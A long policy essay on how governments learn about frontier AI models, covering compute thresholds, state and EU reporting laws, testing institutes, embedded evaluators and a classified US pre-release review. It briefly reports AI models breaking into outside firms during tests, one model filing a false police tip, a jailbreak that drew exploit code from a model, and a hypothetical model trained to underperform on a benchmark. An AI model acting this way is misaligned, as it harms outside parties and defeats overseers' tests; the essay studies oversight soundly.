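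Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. That law lets the president make sure American industry can supply the country's defence, and it includes a power to demand information for studies of the industrial base. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security argued in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that makers of military equipment were starting to depend on AI, so the government had to know who was building the most capable models, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The argument is fairly convincing for a model that will help to run a missile launcher, but less so for one whose developer has no defence customers.

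The bureau had already sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. The rule would have made them report every quarter on any large training run planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. Their answers would have been confidential. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person, which is very little for a business that trains frontier models.

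President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. It was one of a long list of orders he revoked together, and there is no reason specific to AI in the Federal Register (2025) text. The bureau apparently never finalised its quarterly reporting rule.

### Counting operations

Training computation is popular with lawmakers because it is easy to calculate. Training a typical language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Each token requires roughly two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out how to change the weights. A model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

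A developer knows both numbers before training starts, so it can warn officials about a model that doesn't exist yet, which no capability evaluation can do. Outsiders have a harder time working out how much computation a model used. Epoch AI has identified at least 33 models that probably used 10^25 operations or more, but where developers publish no details, it has to estimate the computation from benchmark scores. Those scores measure ability, which is what the law uses computation to estimate.

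The law's guess gets worse every year because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10, but its individual estimates run from 2 to 400 and it calls the method "quite unreliable". If the yearly factor is g, a model that once needed 10^26 operations will need 10^26 / g^t after t years:

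| Yearly factor | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a company could now use well under 10^25 operations, the threshold in EU law, to match a model that only just reached the American threshold in late 2023.

The leading companies' newest models will probably stay above a fixed computing threshold, because these companies use more computation even as their methods improve. That is enough for a government that wants to see new abilities when they first appear. But a government that wants to know about everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered universities and small firms. *The Closing Window* points out that this approach would fail completely if someone could train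 such a model on a single consumer graphics chip.

Companies can also get more ability from a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A company can also distil another company's model, which means training its own model on the other's outputs, or spend more computation each time its own model runs. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 5% of its attempts, and a program can check whether each attack works. With 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%, without any more training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model did more computation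 when it ran. OpenAI's small o1-mini model showed that the effect is real.

Ansari also proposes monitoring models in use, partly through the cloud companies that run them. Of the paper's 20 methods, 15 use technology that is already sold commercially. A capable state that ran the model itself could get around all 20. Checking individual requests would also reveal what ordinary people ask their chatbots, which is far more intrusive than counting operations in a data centre. Ansari treats training thresholds as a useful first filter, and that seems right, since officials can use them to decide which companies to question but not to identify which models are dangerous.

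### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American reporting law. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before releasing it, according to Brookings. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and review it every year.

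Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These assessments could warn officials about a model before it goes on sale, but they are the companies' own, and the state doesn't test the models.

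California may pass incident reports to the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but it doesn't have to, so the reports may not reach the people who defend the country's networks. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the extra duties, and trivial for the largest. Executives might worry more about a lawsuit that showed their company had lied about a dangerous model than about the fine.

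Companies don't have to report under New York's RAISE Act until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. It now defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

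New York kept a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law and can write further rules. The law firm Davis Polk says the office may also accept federal rules in place of New York's own incident reporting, so that companies would not have to report the same event twice.

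### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws since December 2025, when the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every such attempt and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the president, because an executive order can't repeal a state law. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only if Congress has given it that power.

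Congress could override state AI laws itself. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In exchange, auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

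For monitoring alone, the trade might be a good one, because an auditor who looks inside a company twice a year could learn more than a state office that reads the company's summaries. But if Congress froze the state laws before the audits began, there would be a period with neither state reporting nor audits. Congress had not passed an override by late November, and SB 53 was still in force.

### The EU AI Act

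The European Union's law gives officials much stronger powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can apply the same duties to a sufficiently capable model below the threshold, which could include a small model like o1-mini.

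Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times what California could seek for one violation. The EU let enforcement for general-purpose models go ahead, but it has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

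The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and there is little public evidence yet of how it uses them. It is also unclear how the duties work for a model that a company uses only internally. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act does apply to such use, with narrow exceptions, but notes that the details are undeveloped.

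The EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A frontier model with civilian customers is still covered if an army also uses it, but a targeting program that runs on the same model is not. The AI Office could therefore find out how well a model hacks without learning anything about how a European army uses it.

### Testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Like the US Commerce Department's centre, it relies on companies to let it test their models voluntarily. A company can refuse, hand over a model late or limit what the testers may do.

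Officials can still learn more through cooperation than through a legal demand. For its Zero Energy test, AISI switched off the hacking safeguards on two OpenAI models, which a customer can't do. An unwilling company could satisfy a legal demand by giving access to the ordinary product and assigning an unhelpful engineer. But an institute that relies on goodwill has a reason to be gentle with a company whose models it wants to test again. It also can't compel a developer to cooperate, and a developer that refuses may have the most to hide.

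On June 8, 2026, Germany decided to create its own institute, modeled partly on Britain's. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes how a small core team started work inside two existing agencies, one for information security and one that regulates telecommunications and other networks. The institute is supposed to test frontier models and advise the government, without regulating anyone.

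Industry groups want the institute clearly separate from regulators so that developers will trust it with their models, but both agencies that house it are regulators. An engineer who shows its staff a weakness may reasonably wonder whether the information will reach an enforcement team. Pralle and colleagues suggest a company owned by the federal government, which might also have more flexibility on pay.

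The German government has not decided which risks besides hacking the institute should study, such as biological weapons, or where to base it. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken all want to host it. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) thinks the location matters far less than what happens when the researchers find a serious risk. The institute couldn't stop a release, but it could warn ministers or operators of critical systems, or take its evidence to the EU's AI Office, which can order a company to act. Without a procedure agreed in advance, the institute could spend much of the warning time deciding whom to tell.

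British prime minister Andy Burnham wants more countries to agree on common rules. In a November 30 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). So for now AISI will keep relying on agreements. The compact is only a proposal, and the G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes detailed commitments unlikely. A promise to share incident reports across borders would still be useful, because each current law sends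 them to one government.

### Evaluators inside companies

Testing institutes usually see a finished or nearly finished model. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The METR staff may therefore notice a new ability months before a release, or learn that the company's engineers ignored a test result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks.

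Unlike a bank examiner, who works for the state and reports to a regulator that can force the bank to change, METR can only publish its reports. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the groups publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A two-month delay would use up much of the few months defenders have before open-weight models catch up.

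There is no known arrangement for either company's evaluators to send their unredacted findings to a government. This matters because the passages a company has good reason to remove are often the ones network defenders need. For example, the public shouldn't get a working description of how a model broke into a type of server, but the server's manufacturer and the national cybersecurity agency should. A company could solve this by agreeing that a named agency receives the full report when the company does. Another weakness is that a company can end the whole evaluation arrangement if it dislikes the results, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

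### Incidents and whistleblowers

During 2026, AI companies' own tests led to break-ins at outside firms. Some incidents were disclosed sooner than others. METR published an investigation of the best-known break-in in August, about a month after it happened. But when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, the police did not find out for two months. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

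California's law might not have helped. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company with poor logs could go months without reporting an incident and not break the law. The law also excludes many incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that losing control of a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, which a false tip or a stolen file usually doesn't. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards can also count, which might cover some break-ins.

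The report can be very short. It must include the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Officials learn from this that an incident happened, but the required details aren't enough for another company to prevent a similar one. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a firm that discovers an AI model in its network doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it.

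An employee may be the only person who can tell officials that a company's report is false. SB 53 strengthens legal protection for staff who report safety violations, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The main protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have less protection. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. National Law Review described a ban on retaliation in New York's RAISE Act before the March 2026 amendment, but the final version may not include it.

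A protected employee still has to find an official who understands the warning and can act on it. Staff at an emergency office that normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes may not know how to assess a complaint about a badly designed hacking test.

The table compares what reaches officials through each channel, which is often less than the company or evaluator knows.

| Channel | What officials see | When | Compulsory? |
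|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | Training plans, security measures, companies' own test results | Before and after training | Yes, until revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Published reports, summaries of internal risks, incidents | At release, every three months, and within 15 days or 24 hours of discovering an incident | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published reports, incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
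| EU AI Act | Notifications, documents, incidents, and the model on demand | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, then on request | Yes, except for exclusively military or security systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Sometimes before release | No |
| German institute | Its own test results, though access is not settled | Not settled | No |
| METR at Anthropic | The published report, after redactions | On publication | No |
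| Four assessors at OpenAI | The published reports, after redactions | On publication, possibly after a delay | No |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever the employee knows | Any time | No, but the law protects some employees |

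## The classified American review before release, and the objection from secrecy

Since President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order, no general federal law has required a company to show the US government a frontier model before release. Trump asked companies to do so voluntarily in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed officials, prompted the order. Much of the resulting review is secret, and even some supporters of government testing of frontier models object to the secrecy.

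### What the order contains

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for companies.

The benchmark measures hacking ability, and only a model that reaches a certain threshold is a covered frontier model. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus would fall outside the review if it were bad at hacking.

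The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting other officials, but the order is vague about what that word covers. Grammatically, it seems to mean the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to include the decision on each model, which is probably what the White House intended, since the order assigns that decision to nobody else.

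Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model. The developer and the government choose these partners together to protect critical infrastructure. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

A company that hands over an unreleased model risks losing its most valuable secret. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure, how officials may use the model, and theft by insiders, but leaves the details to the framework. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

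Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute anyway. But the order does not change agencies' existing legal powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models ten days later.

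A separate part of the order sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Its staff are supposed to confirm that reported flaws are real, keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans, decide which flaws are most urgent and help distribute the fixes.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Kestrel on March 1, and its testers find that it can break into secured networks. The company asks the government whether Kestrel is covered. NSA staff run the classified benchmark, and on March 8 the director decides that Kestrel is covered. The company may not learn the score, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

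On March 10 the company gives the government access. The tests needn't take long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours. At that rate, one copy of a similar model could make 46 runs in 30 days, and officials could run many copies at once. They would need most of the month to work out which real systems were vulnerable and whom to warn.

Meanwhile, the company and the officials choose a bank, a browser maker and an electricity company as trusted partners, which receive Kestrel on April 9. The electricity company uses Kestrel to find a flaw in a controller that hundreds of utilities have installed, and reports it to the clearinghouse. Staff there confirm the flaw and contact the manufacturer, which writes a fix.

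The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model before everyone else. If the company releases Kestrel on April 10, the partners get one day to find and fix flaws, and a utility that wasn't on the list gets none. If the company waits until June, the partners get nearly two months.

The company could also have refused at any stage. If it had never asked about Kestrel, the order would have given the government no way to test the model before release. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

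### A framework that nobody published

The clearinghouse opened first. The White House (2026) announced it as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, twelve days after the deadline, and said it was already receiving reports of flaws. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

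GOLD EAGLE's future is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it. GOLD EAGLE also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, which Congress has been extending for short periods. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if those protections lapsed.

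On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework isn't classified, but an official reportedly said this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

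The administration has kept different parts of the review secret to different degrees:

| Part of the review | Status | Who outside government has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests and threshold | Classified | Not known |
| Text of the framework | Unclassified but unpublished | At least three companies, in draft |
| How officials choose trusted partners | Unpublished | Not known |
| Companies taking part in GOLD EAGLE | Unnamed at launch | Presumably the companies themselves |

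In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, also dated August 3, five Democrats made nine requests of the administration. They asked, among other things, which legal powers officials were relying on, whether outside experts could help with the benchmark, how a company could appeal, and how officials would distinguish a single trick that gets past a model's safeguards from a dangerous ability. They gave the administration 30 days to reply, and it is unclear whether they got an answer.

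The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group wants the framework's text, terms, participants and criteria for access, but not the classified tests. It reached an agreement with the administration that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to hand over key documents. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) confirmed on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished, and no public text seems to have appeared by early December.

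### The testing centre moves towards the White House

Before the order, the Commerce Department's testing centre did most of this work. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and other leading companies joined them later, according to the James Madison Institute. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order doesn't name the centre, but it directs the agencies to consult the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

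About a week after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing.

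The objections came from both parties. In a June 26 letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked that the centre resume publishing where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese software. He supported a role for the NSA as well as renewed publication.

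Some of the centre's work still reached the public, including the DualChem chemistry benchmark and an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. But neither includes the centre's findings on an unreleased American model.

In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The two reports probably describe the same change, and neither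 shows that CAISSI has formally left the Commerce Department.

CAISI was already weak. It had a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

Moving the centre closer to the president could make it easier for its testers to get senior officials to notice a model like Mythos Preview, and might also bring more money. But a White House that wants American AI to succeed has a reason to tone down a finding that would embarrass an American company. That would be less worrying if CAISSI still published its reports, because other researchers could notice when its conclusions didn't fit the evidence.

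### The case for testing in secret

A realistic hacking test is partly a set of instructions for hacking. If the NSA's benchmark includes a flaw that nobody has fixed, publishing the test would reveal it to attackers. Publishing the results can help attackers too. If they showed that only one of two models could get past a certain kind of firewall, a criminal would know which one to pay for.

Publishing the tests would also make them easier to cheat on. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50, and Kestrel can solve 60. If Kestrel's developer learns 25 of the tasks, 15 of which Kestrel can solve, the developer can train it to fail those 15. Kestrel's score falls to 45, so it is no longer covered, but it is just as dangerous to a real network.

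Foreign intelligence services would also read a published test. If it included one method of breaking into a network but not another, they might guess that the NSA knew how to detect the first and had missed the second. A list of trusted partners would help them too, because a spy who can't get into Anthropic might find it easier to steal access from a regional electricity company.

Finally, companies may disclose more if they trust officials to keep it secret. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face questions about how they designed and trained their models and what went wrong in safety tests. A company that feared its answers might be published would say less, or nothing, and under a voluntary system officials could do little about it.

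Together these are strong reasons to keep the test tasks secret, and fairly strong reasons to protect company information and the partners' names. They are much weaker reasons to keep the framework secret. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how a company appeals a decision, and the administration decided that the text didn't need to be classified.

The threshold is somewhere in between. Keeping it secret makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it, but the developer may be able to work it out. Suppose a developer has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, that ranks models in the same order as the NSA's. Each time the developer submits a version and learns whether it is covered, it can halve the range in which the threshold must lie. Seven submissions would narrow that range to less than one point, because 100 divided by 2^7 is about 0.8.

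Some evidence also suggests that companies will cooperate with a testing body that publishes reports. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Commerce Department's centre early access for about two years while it was still releasing them. But the reports Budd singled out were about Chinese models, so they don't show how an American company would react to an unflattering report about its own models.

Classifying information also doesn't guarantee it stays secret. The Congressional Research Service warns that if federal computers hold sensitive details about several companies' models, those computers become an attractive target.

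### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can judge the Zero Energy result more accurately because AISI disclosed its mistake with the router's settings. If the NSA's benchmark contained a similar mistake, the agency might classify too many models as covered, and nobody outside would know why. AISI explained its mistake without publishing a guide to breaking into the network.

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. The comparison is a little unfair, since no hostile power benefits from crash-test results. But buyers do lose useful information when AI test results are secret. A hospital, for example, can't consult the NSA's results before deciding whether to give a model access to its network.

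The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. An agency that has chosen a bad test will have trouble noticing, because it checks its judgement against that test's results. It may also be reluctant to admit a mistake that only its own staff know about.

The NSA has a more specific conflict of interest. It protects some networks and spies on others, and a software flaw is most useful for spying while nobody has fixed it. If NSA testers used Kestrel to find a flaw in a widely used program, they would have to decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for spying. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used a stolen NSA tool that exploited a flaw the agency had reportedly kept to itself for years.

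AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret, because others are more likely to find it too. If the chance of somebody else finding it is 1% a month, the chance within a year is 11%. If attackers with good models raise the monthly chance to 10%, the chance within a year rises to 72%. An NSA official who weighed this properly would report more flaws than before, though one who had just found a way into a Chinese ministry might still want to keep the flaw secret.

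Nothing public shows that the NSA is using the review to collect flaws. In July it joined CISA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in publishing advice on how to report flaws responsibly, according to Inside Privacy. Trusted partners can also report flaws they find, so the NSA doesn't control everything that reaches manufacturers. The greater concern is the 30 days when only the government has the model. The order allows limits on how officials use the model during that time, which could forbid the NSA from searching for flaws to exploit, but those limits would be in the unpublished framework.

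Outsiders also can't tell whether officials choose trusted partners fairly. If one browser maker gets Kestrel a month before its competitor, it can fix its browser's flaws first and advertise a safer product. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, gives a hypothetical political example in which the Republican National Committee gets early access before an election and the Democratic National Committee doesn't. It offers no evidence that this has happened. But even officials who chose every partner on merit would struggle to prove it, because nobody knows what the criteria are.

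Protect Democracy argues that the secrecy disables the usual checks on government. A company that officials reject can't find out why, and a court can't review a decision it doesn't know about. The group also points out that OpenAI and METR each published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks. Researchers trying to prevent another such incident don't know whether the government's review tests for that kind of behaviour, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap they assume it covers.

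Allied governments have a related problem. One of the open questions Conner lists is whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so the framework apparently doesn't ban sharing completely, but a rule against sharing before release could still give Britain less warning.

### Two black boxes

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, examines secret institutions that use AI. National security agencies are the first box, because the public can't see how they make decisions. AI models are the second, because even the people who use them often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer.

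Democracies have some experience dealing with secrecy. A member of an intelligence committee can get a security clearance, read an analyst's memo and decide whether the reasoning makes sense. But if the analyst relied on a model, the member may find a conclusion with no reasoning that anyone can follow. Deeks worries that this will make it harder for legislators, judges and even an agency's own lawyers to tell whether its decisions are lawful and competent.

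She is mainly concerned with governments that use AI to make their own security decisions, such as whom to target. Her argument applies less strongly to a test of a company's model. When Kestrel attacks a simulated network, testers can see whether it stole the password, and a second team can repeat the attempt. They can confirm that the attack worked without understanding the model's weights.

Explaining what the result means is much harder. Testers may not know whether Kestrel would succeed on a slightly different network. If it failed a task, they may not know whether it lacked the skill or recognised the test. The NSA director has to give a yes or no based on these uncertain results. An overseer with a clearance would therefore need technical staff who could rerun the tests and try others, as well as permission to read the file.

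Deeks also looks to companies and allied governments as possible checks, since they see some of what the public can't. The companies that reviewed the draft framework could have objected to unfair terms. But a large developer has little reason to object to terms that suit it and shut out smaller competitors, and it will want the NSA's goodwill when it submits its next model.

### Options between secrecy and full publication

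The simplest option is to publish the rules and keep the test tasks secret. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. For example, a utility might have to serve at least 100,000 people and be able to install an urgent fix within a week. A utility that officials turned down could then see whether it qualified, and a journalist could ask why officials had accepted a company that clearly didn't qualify. Officials could publish the criteria without naming any partner. But the criteria wouldn't show whether the benchmark was any good.

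The federation's other proposal deals with that. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models and the standards used to judge them. These centres do long-term research for the government and already have secure buildings and technical staff. Restrictions on their outside work mean they don't depend on money from AI companies.

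They do depend on government money, though. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a centre that criticised the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its main customer. Federal agencies would also keep the final decision and could ignore the centre's advice without telling anyone. Requiring the NSA director to give written reasons for overruling an assessor would help, at least if somebody outside the agency could read them. The federation concedes that another assessor would take extra time, and the whole window is only 30 days. If the assessment took ten of those days and nobody could warn defenders until it was finished, it would use up a third of the window.

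Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would separate the two roles by law. A board based at NIST would design the tests, and developers would have to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release. The NSA could offer guidance but not block the release. Developers would also have to list their frontier models in a public register, so people would at least know that a model existed. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill contains no procedure for resolving disputes over results and doesn't explain how companies would take part in a classified review. The law firm thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of this Congress.

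Congress could also inspect the system in private. The five senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, which is a sensible division. Members with clearances could compare the list of trusted partners with the criteria, ask how many flaws the NSA had found and check how many it had reported. This is probably the best check on the NSA's conflict of interest, because the evidence would be too sensitive to publish. But few members could judge a hacking benchmark without expert help, and those who found a problem might be unable to describe it in public. A committee run by the president's party also may not investigate thoroughly.

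The last option is to publish results after a delay. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match a closed model's hacking abilities. After that, a report on the closed model would tell attackers little that they couldn't find out by downloading an open one. Details of a particular software flaw should wait until most users have installed the fix, which may take much longer. Researchers could then find mistakes in the tests, and the prospect of this scrutiny would give the NSA a reason to be careful. But developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the NSA might have used a faulty test on several more before anyone outside could point out the fault.

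## When monitoring becomes control over release

Some critics fear that officials who can examine a model before release will soon decide whether the company may release it. Executive Order 14409 rules out using its voluntary review to create a licensing system. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to make Anthropic apply for a licence.

### Eighteen days in June

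On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg (2026).

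The order covered "deemed exports". Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Canadian engineer at a bank in Chicago would therefore have needed a licence to use Fable 5, and so would Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

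Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw.

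More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. On June 26 he let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

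In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reinstating it and offered no hearing or appeal.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order. He explained that none of them had to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is-informed" letter, which the bureau sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence.

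### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

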